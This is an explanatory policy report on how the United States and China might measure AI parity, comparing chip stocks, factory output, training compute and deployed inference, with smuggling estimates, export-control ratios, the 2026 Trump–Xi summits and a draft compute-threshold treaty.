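# Defining AI parity between rival states: chips, compute and capability as yardsticks

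## What AI parity means and what a yardstick must do

Two rival countries have AI parity when both accept that their artificial intelligence programmes are equal or stand in a fixed ratio. Parity is always judged on a stated measure, or yardstick, such as the number of chips each country owns or the test scores of its best models. Two countries can be level on one yardstick and far apart on another, so a claim of parity has no definite meaning unless it names the yardstick. The idea comes from arms control, where naval powers once compared warship tonnage and nuclear powers compared missiles. The relevant rivals now are the United States and China, which have the two leading AI programmes.

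### Why rivals would want a shared measure

Suppose two governments each worry that the other will pull far ahead in AI, and each would slow down if the other did. If they only promise to be careful, neither has anything specific to hold the other to. They could instead agree to a numerical limit, such as a maximum number of chips or amount of computation in one training run, but they would also have to agree on what the number counts.

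An agreement needs no yardstick if each country would restrain itself whatever the other did. In 2024, for example, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. Each thought the policy sensible for itself, and the diplomats negotiated only when and how to announce it. A country that holds back only because its rival does the same needs a yardstick to tell how much its rival is holding back.

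Each side fears a shift in power that it could not reverse. A country that falls behind in steel can build more mills later. In AI, the worry is that the leader will use its systems to speed up its own research, or to gain military and cyber advantages that let it hold the follower back, until the follower can no longer catch up. Experts dispute whether leads in AI compound in this way, but a government that gives the possibility even modest weight has a reason to race.

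A little arithmetic shows what this fear does to the choice of yardstick. Let racing cost a country C, in money and in accidents from hurried work, and let falling behind for good cost it L. If it races, it runs a chance q of falling behind for good. Under an agreement it runs a chance r, because the rival may cheat or because the yardstick may miss what matters. The agreement is worth signing if

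r × L < C + q × L, which is the same as r − q < C / L.

If C is 10 and L is 1,000, the country can tolerate an agreement that raises its chance of permanent defeat by up to one percentage point. The worse the feared loss, the less imprecision it can accept in the yardstick. A follower that expects to lose the race has a high q, so even an agreement with an imprecise yardstick may improve its odds. But the leader has a low q and will want a much more precise yardstick.

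### From chip factory to deployed AI

The candidate yardsticks measure different points in the same production chain, which starts in a chip factory. Machines there etch circuits onto silicon discs called wafers, which workers cut and package into chips. An AI chip is a processor designed mainly to train or run AI models in data centres. Factory capacity, measured in wafers or chips a year, limits how fast a country's stock of chips can grow and how soon it could replace any it gave up.

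The finished chips go into data centres, large buildings full of servers and the equipment to power and cool them. Counting the chips there gives the stock. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into a common unit, most often the H100, a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. A chip with twice the rated performance of an H100 counts as two H100 equivalents, written 2 H100e.

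Chips supply compute, or computing power. The word can mean either a rate (operations per second) or a total (all the operations a job uses). The total is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

Training uses compute to adjust the very large set of numbers that make up a model. The computers take in an example, compare the model's output with the desired one, shift each number slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this over an enormous quantity of data. A run's training compute is the total number of operations it uses, measured in FLOP. If 100,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations a second, achieve 40% of their rated speed for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), the training compute is 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

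A model's quality also depends on the algorithm, the step-by-step method by which the computers learn from the data. If a laboratory finds an algorithm that reaches the same result with half the computation, its chips can do what twice as many did before, and outsiders who count its chips will not notice. Effective compute is meant to account for this by multiplying compute by a factor for how efficiently the algorithms use it.

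Once a model exists, testers can score it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks. They can also compare scores over time to find the lead time, which is how many months ago the leader reached the follower's current score.

The last stage is deployment. Running a finished model is called inference, and it can use the same chips that trained the model. A data centre can spend months training one new model or running many copies of an old one. A government that fears automated cyberattacks may care as much about how many copies its rival can run as about how capable each copy is.

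| Yardstick | Where it takes its reading | Typical unit | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Before the chips exist | Wafers or chips a year | Input |
| Chip stock | Data centres | H100e | Input |
| Researchers and data | Laboratories | People; amount of data | Input |
| Training compute | One training run | FLOP | Input |
| Effective compute | A training run, with a correction for the algorithm | FLOP × efficiency factor | Input, with a correction drawn from results |
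| Benchmark results | The finished model | Test score | Capability |
| Lead time | Both sides' models over time | Months | Capability |
| Deployed AI | Models at work | Compute spent on inference | Input |

The last column shows the main division among yardsticks, between input measures, which count what goes into AI, and capability measures, which score what the finished systems can do. Deployed AI comes at the end of the chain but is still an input measure, because it counts the computation that models use rather than the quality of their work. Effective compute combines the two kinds of measure, because researchers can estimate the efficiency factor only from how well the resulting models perform.

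Officials switch between yardsticks without saying so. In a television interview in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead, and also that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own range of chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first claim is about the laboratories' technology and the second is about chipmaking, and a country could be years behind in making chips but only months behind in models.

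### Equal totals, agreed ratios, equal ceilings

People use "parity" for at least three arrangements, and a negotiator who accepts one of them has not accepted the others. Imagine that country A owns chips worth 10 million H100e and country B owns 2 million. (The real gap between the United States and China is also large, and in the American favour.)

Equal totals is the plainest meaning of parity and the hardest on the leader. Both states must end up with the same amount, so either A gives up 8 million, B acquires 8 million, or each closes part of the gap.

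Under an agreed ratio, the two sides fix a proportion and keep to it. A ratio of 5 to 1 would freeze the present position. The naval treaty of 1922 is a precedent. It allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to the United States. A ratio lets the leader keep its rank, but the follower's government has to tell its public that it agreed to second place.

Under equal ceilings, neither side may exceed a common maximum, and neither has to reach it. The effect depends almost entirely on where the ceiling is set. At 12 million H100e, it constrains neither country yet. At 10 million, A has to stop building while B may grow fivefold, and at 6 million, A has to dispose of 4 million while B may still triple its stock. All three ceilings formally treat the countries the same, but B may never have the money or factories to use its allowance, so a wide gap can last as long as the agreement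 does.

Not every yardstick suits every arrangement. Countries can transfer or scrap chips, so any of the three arrangements could work for chips in principle. Benchmark results are better suited to ceilings. Two countries could each promise not to train a model that scores above a certain level, but a country can hardly lower its score to its rival's by giving up what its engineers know. Lead time already compares the two sides, so parity in lead time can only mean a lead of zero months or another lead that both accept.

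### Four tests for a yardstick

The first test is whether a higher reading means that a country is more able to do what its rival fears. A large stock of chips used to recommend videos is a poor sign of military danger, though its owner could switch the chips to other work within weeks. A chip count also understates the danger of a modest stock running an excellent algorithm.

A yardstick also needs definitions that both sides apply in the same way, even in awkward cases. They must agree, for example, on whether a graphics card for video games is an AI chip if a few thousand of them together can train a model, and on whose total includes American chips that a Chinese company rents in a third country. Treaty drafters often settle such cases with a counting rule, a clause that fixes how an object counts regardless of what it actually carries or can do. This makes the count clearer but somewhat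 less accurate.

The third test is whether a government can produce the figure for its own side, regardless of whether anyone believes it. A yardstick may fail this test even if both sides define it in the same way. Private companies own most AI chips, and they continually buy, rent, resell and retire them, so a government with no register of sales would have to estimate its country's stock. Training compute is easier to count, because a laboratory can read the total for a run from its own records.

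The fourth test is whether the rival can check the count. Training compute looks much weaker here, because a foreign government cannot see the training records. It can use satellites and intercepted signals, which diplomats call national technical means, to detect a new chip factory or the power lines into a data centre. These methods do not reveal what the chips inside are computing, and a finished model is a file that a courier could carry in a bag. The check can be imperfect as long as it catches a violation big enough to matter, early enough for the other side to respond before the violator achieves breakout, a rapid or secret build-up beyond the agreed limits.

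A yardstick that fails any of the four tests raises r, the chance in the arithmetic above of falling behind for good while keeping to the agreement. But the tests conflict, because the closer a measurement is to the factory end of the chain, the easier it is to check and the weaker it is as evidence of what the AI can do.

### The summits of 2026

No yardstick is under negotiation. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December and discussed AI each time, but they set no limit on its development.

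The talks began with their meeting in Beijing in May. China's foreign ministry confirmed afterwards that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Commentators soon disagreed about its purpose. Chris McGuire, an official under Biden, wanted agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander objected that this would turn the dialogue into an arms-control negotiation. They thought officials should exchange testing methods and safety techniques, with neither side's actions conditional on the other's, and discuss red lines only after the two countries had rebuilt some trust. The governments have so far stayed close to this more modest approach, which would not need a yardstick as McGuire's would.

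Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The official list of results, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), has one item on AI, which sets up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The leaders' remarks show that they were far from agreeing on a limit. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi said AI should always stay under human control, while Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recounts that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This obstacle is different in kind from any problem of measurement, because a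 government that wants to stay ahead is not looking for parity, unless the ratio keeps it in front.

Even these small agreements ran into the problem of definition. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and said both leaders had agreed to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese ministry's list uses "AI" throughout. Superintelligence commonly means AI that far exceeds human ability, which is a much narrower subject. The White House also did not define an "incident". In May, both governments had used the phrase "strategic stability" in their accounts of the Beijing meeting. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two accounts and concluded that the governments did not mean the same thing by it. Liu called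 the ambiguity mutually useful. That may well be true in a communiqué, but in a treaty that limits chips the ambiguity would lead to a dispute over who had broken the limit.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The day after the meeting, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne quotes two versions of Bessent's statement, one covering "any military decisions" and the other only "major" military actions. The narrower version could leave out most of what an army does. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for coordination on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but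 does not mention a military understanding. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that more than a week later neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Whatever its scope, the understanding concerns how AI is used, so each side could keep to it regardless of how many chips the other owned.

Meanwhile, the US was still acting unilaterally on chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese entities rent. Disputes over chips and export controls were still unresolved when the leaders parted, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The leaders plan to meet a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariff cuts and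 the future of a trade truce are among the unresolved issues.

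## Counting chips, or counting the factories that make them

American export controls rest on the belief that a country's supply of chips largely decides how far it can go in AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to enriched uranium. The principles of a nuclear bomb have been public for decades, but enriched uranium is hard to get because only large, expensive plants can produce it. Methods for training AI have also spread, through published papers and released models, while the chips remain scarce and hard to make. If the comparison holds, two rivals could balance their AI programmes by counting chips, much as inspectors account for nuclear material.

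Unlike a model file, a chip can't be copied and is in only one place at a time. A handful of companies design nearly all AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the American designs. Five American companies owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), a tally by the research institute Epoch AI. An official with access to those companies' records could count most of the American stock.

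A country's chip supply also seems to track its AI capability. The United States has far more chips than China and has the better models, though a comparison of two countries proves little. Chinese companies' statements and spending are better evidence. David Feith of the Hudson Institute notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips the major constraint on their ambitions. Executives may exaggerate a shortage in the hope of looser controls, but their industry's spending also suggests a shortage. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia servers can sell for up to about twice the manufacturer's price on the Chinese black market.

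### What a chip equivalent leaves out

The rated performance that analysts compare when they convert chips into H100e is usually the top speed at arithmetic on 8-bit numbers (numbers stored in eight binary digits). Aqib Zakaria used this measure in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. These are Zakaria's estimates, rounded, for five of the main chips that China bought legally or made itself:

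| Chip | Number | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 0.32 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 1.00 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 0.34 | 202,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 0.77 | 499,000 |

Raw chip counts overstate the computing power of the country with weaker chips. Nearly 3 million chips, for example, can be equivalent to fewer than 1.1 million Nvidia H100s (H100e). Barath Harithas, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, forecast in its paper *Securing the AGI Laurel* that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million at the end of 2025. That is a ratio of about three to one, and Harithas added that the gap in computing power was larger because the American chips were better.

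Converting chips to H100e by arithmetic speed also distorts the count, because it ignores memory speed. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with fast memory but arithmetic slow enough to stay under American limits, at about 15% of the H100's rate. But a chip running a finished model spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and the H20 reads its memory at about 4 terabytes a second, against 3.35 for the H100. Zakaria thinks the H20 is arguably better than the H100 for serving users. If negotiators converted by memory speed, China's 1.5 million H20s would count as nearly 1.8 million H100s, eight times the figure in the table. The H200 raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that it has the same processor as the H100 and better memory, so it performs better at inference, yet the two chips count equally in H100e.

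Chips that train a model together must also exchange results constantly, and the links between them are slower than the memory inside them. In a group of eight Nvidia B200s, the chips read their own memories at a combined 64 terabytes a second but exchange data at only 14.4. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two imaginary countries that own 2 million H100e each. Nvidiana has about 1.55 million chips, 300,000 of them new and packed into a few data centres. Huaweiopolis has about 7 million, most of them old or weak, with only 50,000 new ones scattered over several sites. Huaweiopolis must spread any large job over more chips, so it depends more on the slow links, and the article concludes that only Nvidiana could train the next generation of models. Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, had argued that China could simply put more chips together and that Huawei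 is good at networking. The article replies that no outside link can feed a chip as fast as its own memory does. Even if Huang is partly right, a treaty that measured compute in H100e would treat the two countries as equal although they would be unequal in practice.

Some analysts count in B300e instead, after Nvidia's newer B300, which has roughly two and a half times the H100's rated 8-bit speed. Changing the reference chip doesn't affect the ratio between the two countries' totals, but changing the type of arithmetic can. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, process 4-bit numbers at about twice their 8-bit speed, while the older Hopper chips (the H100, H200 and H20) get no speedup from 4-bit numbers. A 4-bit count would therefore make each Blackwell chip count for about twice as much, and the United States has most of those chips.

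Better units are possible. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. If one country's purchases followed that trend while its rival kept adding older chips, the first country would gain more than 75% on its rival in capacity to run agents without any change in the H100e ratio. A treaty could adopt the newer index, but its drafters would have to agree on which workload the index represents and would probably have to revise it with every generation of chips.

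### Eleven to one, or six to one

The size of the American lead depends on how one counts it. *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Pilz and Khan, 2026) puts the lead in computing power at about 11 to 1 when chips are counted by location, and about 8 to 1 when they are counted by the user's home country. The lead is about 10 to 1 between the top five developers on each side, and about 6 to 1 in memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips read their memory. One would expect the lower bandwidth ratio because China owns so many H20s, which have high memory bandwidth relative to their computing power.

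The ratio by user is lower than the ratio by location because Chinese companies rent computing power abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used around 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. If China has 1 unit of computing power on its soil and the United States has 11, Chinese companies would need to rent another 0.375 units abroad to bring the ratio down to 8 to 1, assuming the American total stays the same. That would be over a quarter of the computing power they use.

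The counting method affects what a treaty would require. Suppose the two governments agreed to freeze their positions at 8 to 1. If their officials counted by user, neither side would have to do anything. If they counted by location, the United States would be over its allowance and have to dispose of more than a quarter of its chips or let China increase its stock by almost 40%.

American policy has recently moved towards counting chips by who uses them. The Commerce Department's November rule requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). If the rule works, the two ratios should converge, because Chinese companies will have less computing power to rent.

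Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where chips have ended up since 2022. Its *Geopolitics of AI* gives 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, including the chips China makes itself. That ratio of roughly 7 to 1 is well below Pilz and Khan's 11 to 1, although both estimates are based on location. Epoch's starting date may explain some of the difference, because its total includes a time when China could still buy chips close to Nvidia's best. Epoch's tally by owner gives a wider gap of about 14 to 1, with Chinese companies holding just over 5% at the end of 2025 and the five largest American owners alone holding over 70%. But it leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

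### How many chips China has

Every one of these ratios has a Chinese total underneath it, and outsiders do not know that total to within a factor of two. Zakaria's attempt to add it up from the supply side has four parts:

| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
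| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Rented chips are the largest part of the count and the least certain. Zakaria asked the four big American cloud providers what share of their capacity serves Chinese companies, and none would say. Zakaria also doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because of delays over long distances. But the Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have been training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, so these chips probably belong in the count.

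Epoch AI puts the world total at about 20 million H100e. Zakaria's central estimate implies a US-to-China ratio of about 6 to 1 if all the compute outside China is American, an assumption that overstates the US share. Across the full range of the estimate, the ratio could be anywhere from 3 to 1 to 10 to 1.

Smuggling has attracted the most careful work. In *Diversion and resale*, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of all China's computing power. The researchers used two methods. First, they looked for chips diverted from legal supply chains and found almost 300,000 H100e in indictments and press investigations. Half of that came from one case, in which American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment. After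 adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling, the researchers reached a median of about 530,000 H100e. Second, they multiplied the likely number of black-market dealers in China by the likely sales of each, which gave a median of about 700,000.

The overlap is somewhat reassuring, but the result depends heavily on the assumed share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumed a range of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. From the same evidence, a detection rate of 10% implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%. A single news story can also change such estimates a lot, as when Zakaria's figure for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when the Supermicro case became public.

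Later evidence supports the view that the quantities are large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports a later estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. That is enough power for over a million H100s, if each draws about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the servers and cooling.

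In a second ChinaTalk article, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino tried to check the total by starting from the work the chips do. He estimated that China's chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and surveillance need the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. Chips in service are busy perhaps 55% of the time, so this work needs about 431,000 H100 equivalents. Training needs about 128,000 more, which brings the minimum to about 558,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of the chips China has acquired are working at any moment, because the rest are in transit, in new clusters still starting up, or idle between jobs. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's total.

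The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible for the share of chips in use. That gives a total anywhere from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million, which covers most of Zakaria's range. An 80% idle fleet is also hard to reconcile with the shortages that Chinese executives describe. The exercise does show that the known workloads need at least half a million H100e, if Corvino's usage figures are about right.

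An agreement could replace the estimates with declarations, but companies holding smuggled chips would have a reason not to declare them. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so the Chinese owners have little to fear from their own government. Their suppliers abroad, though, could face American prosecution, and a company that declared its chips might be unable to get more. Negotiators would probably have to offer some kind of amnesty to get a usable starting figure.

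### The largest concentration

The range of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate spans about 1.3 million H100e, enough for 13 clusters of 100,000 H100s. The largest American training runs used clusters of roughly that size when Harithas wrote for CSIS. Harithas mainly argued that such clusters matter more than national totals, because China needs fewer chips than the United States as long as it has enough in one place for at least one laboratory to match the best American ones. Harithas judged that China could already assemble a cluster of 100,000 chips, and could possibly keep up as American clusters grew to 300,000–500,000.

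Pooling chips could let a country with fewer of them match its rival's leading project. If America's 10 million H100e were split evenly among five companies and China's 2 million all went to one, the national ratio would be 5 to 1, but the leading project on each side would have 2 million. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, similarly argues that Google, probably the company with the most computing power, has only about 15% of the world's advanced supply and DeepSeek has barely 1%, so a Chinese government that pooled its companies' chips could catch up or even lead.

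Chinese companies have not so far pooled their computing power. Pilz and Khan put the ratio of American to Chinese computing power at about 10 to 1 for the top five developers and about 8 to 1 for all users, so the American supply is if anything more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Pooling would also be difficult, because the Chinese companies are competitors and own a mixture of chips that do not work well together.

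The case for national totals gets stronger over longer periods. Harithas expected a single leading model to need millions of chips by 2030, and at that scale a country with a small total could no longer compensate by concentrating its chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) adds that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more than any one training run. A country with few chips may still produce one excellent model but lack the capacity to run it for millions of users or to try out many research ideas. Limits on national totals and on the largest cluster would work better together, although each would need its own count. If an agreement counted only national totals, China could still concentrate its chips. A cap on only the largest cluster would leave the American advantage in everything else untouched, and engineers might get round it by training across several sites,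 which China is reportedly doing already.

### Why some would count factories

Any count of chips goes out of date quickly. Chips fail, and those that still work eventually fall too far behind newer ones to be worth the electricity they use. The Institute for Progress estimates in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* that a generation of chips is used to train leading models for about four years. A country that cannot replace its chips will fall behind its rival even if the two start at parity.

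Suppose two countries own 1 million identical chips each and retire a fifth of their stock every year. Country A's factories make 600,000 new chips a year and country B's make 60,000. Each year's stock is 0.8 times the previous year's plus the new output:

| Year | Country A | Country B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1,400,000 | 860,000 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1,720,000 | 748,000 | 2.3 |
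| 3 | 1,976,000 | 658,400 | 3.0 |

If nothing else changes, each state's stock levels off when retirements equal output. This happens at output divided by 0.2, which is 3 million chips for A and 300,000 for B. The stocks then have the same 10 to 1 ratio as the factories' output. An agreement on equal stocks would have lasted only as long as A chose not to use its capacity.

Real production is growing, so the starting stocks matter even less. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, about 60% of all computing power ever sold was sold in the last twelve months.

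China is much further behind in chip production than in its existing stock of chips. Feith cites Institute for Progress estimates that the United States will produce about 6.89 million B300e in 2026 and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000, a ratio of between 43 and 111 to 1. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia alone in 2026. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, puts Huawei's output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, on assumptions generous to Huawei. The three estimates use different methods, and none shows Huawei catching up soon.

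Huawei's problem is partly lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed to print the finest circuits, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, uses older machines and prints a fine pattern in several passes, which is slower and causes more defects. It reached the 7-nanometre generation of chipmaking this way in 2022, and equipment controls have largely held it there since. Harithas mentions reports that Huawei is testing its own extreme-ultraviolet machine and hopes for volume production by 2027. If it succeeds, forecasts based on the present bottleneck will be much too low.

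The other constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need and manufacturers build by stacking memory chips. Chinese companies cannot yet make the recent kinds. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses an older, foreign-made kind that delivers 3.2 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for Nvidia's Blackwell. Epoch AI thinks that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. Much of Huawei's recent production also used processors that TSMC made before the controls tightened, according to ChinaTalk, so Huawei's shipments overstate what China's own factories can sustain.

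Factories have a practical advantage as a yardstick because a new one takes years to build. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) makes this point about the current chip shortage, and it applies equally to breakout. A government that saw its rival start building a large chip factory would have years to respond, whereas a shipment can change a country's stock of chips within weeks.

But it is hard to decide which country a factory should count toward. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so counting by territory would leave out most of the output the United States depends on, while counting by customer would include factories that a war or blockade could cut off. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply. Negotiators would also have to decide whether to count what a factory makes or what it could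 make, because a line that makes phone processors this year could make AI chips next year.

Trade weakens the measure further. In *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025), the Institute for Progress calculated that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 with no exports or smuggling. If Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a chip with half the performance of a B300, the multiple could fall below 4. No Chinese factory could change the balance that much in a year, so a limit on factories would have little effect without a limit on imports.

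### Ratios in American export policy

The United States has already tried such a limit on imports. A January 2026 Commerce Department rule allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to China as long as those sales did not exceed half of sales to American customers. Exporters also had to show that the sales would not reduce the chip capacity available to American buyers (Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*). The chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)).

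The rule let China buy half as many H200s as American customers bought, so it set a ratio for one product rather than for the two countries' total computing power. If American customers bought 1 million H200s, at one H100-equivalent (H100e) each, and 3 million Blackwells, at 2.5 H100e each, they would add 8.5 million H100e. China could then buy 500,000 H200s. The American advantage would be 2 to 1 in H200s but 17 to 1 in all new computing power. Washington also set the limit unilaterally and could withdraw it without China's agreement.

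Shipments under this arrangement have stopped. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the third quarter, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping them and had left them out of its sales forecast (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)).

In December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, proposed a more ambitious ratio, capping China's total AI computing power at 10% of America's. If the United States is again credited with the rest of the world's supply, Zakaria's lowest estimate would put China almost exactly at the cap and his highest would put it at more than three times the cap. Epoch AI's tally of owners, which omits smuggled and rented chips, would put China comfortably under it. Moolenaar's later bill, the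 SCALE Act, dropped the cap. It would allow exports of chips with up to 110% of the performance of the best chip that China can make at scale. An official could apply that threshold after testing a single Huawei chip, but it would not limit how many chips China could buy.

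## Counting how the chips are used: training runs and deployed AI

A chip count treats two countries with identical chips as equal, even if one is training a new model while the other runs old ones for customers. Some analysts would therefore measure how the chips are used, but they disagree about which use matters more. Some argue that rivals should limit training, because it produces new and possibly dangerous abilities. Others argue that inference, or running trained models, matters most, because a model has no economic or military effect until someone uses it.

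### Adding up a training run

There are two ways to calculate training compute. One starts from the model. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the numbers that training adjusts are called parameters. Processing a token takes about two operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives

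training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model with 1 trillion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens would need 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13, or 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The other calculation starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × rated speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that they achieve in practice. An H100 is rated at 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the earlier example of 100,000 chips running for 90 days at 40% utilisation gives about the same total.

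An inspector with access to both the model and the chip records could check one result against the other, but an outsider usually has to guess the utilisation. DeepSeek, for example, disclosed that training its V3 model took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours. Those chips would have performed about 3 × 10^24 operations at 30% utilisation, or about 4.5 × 10^24 at 45%. The disclosed figure may also be too low. In a ChinaTalk estimate of China's needs, Corvino multiplied DeepSeek's hours by 1.5, because Chinese laboratories look more efficient and less dependent on restricted chips if they report using less compute.

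Rivals would also have to agree on which computation belongs to a run. The European Union has already faced this question, because its AI Act places extra duties on developers above a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method of calculation if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. Two companies that both reported 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 0.7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^24, a difference of almost a factor of two.

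Under the European Commission's rules, developers count the computation used for fine-tuning, which is further training for particular purposes, and for generating private training data. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the computation for all 100. It need not count failed experiments, or the training of a larger model whose outputs its own model is trained on. Both exemptions would matter in a comparison between rivals. A Chinese company could train its model on the outputs of an American one, a practice called distillation, and report only its own part of the computation behind the result. Experiments also use a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs.

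### A ban above 10^24 FLOP

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, has drafted a treaty based on training compute. MIRI's researchers fear that superintelligence built with present methods would cause human extinction, and they want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt. The draft, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets these limits:

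| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New run up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| New run from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
| New run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

These limits are low by current standards. The 100,000 H100s in the example above would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours.

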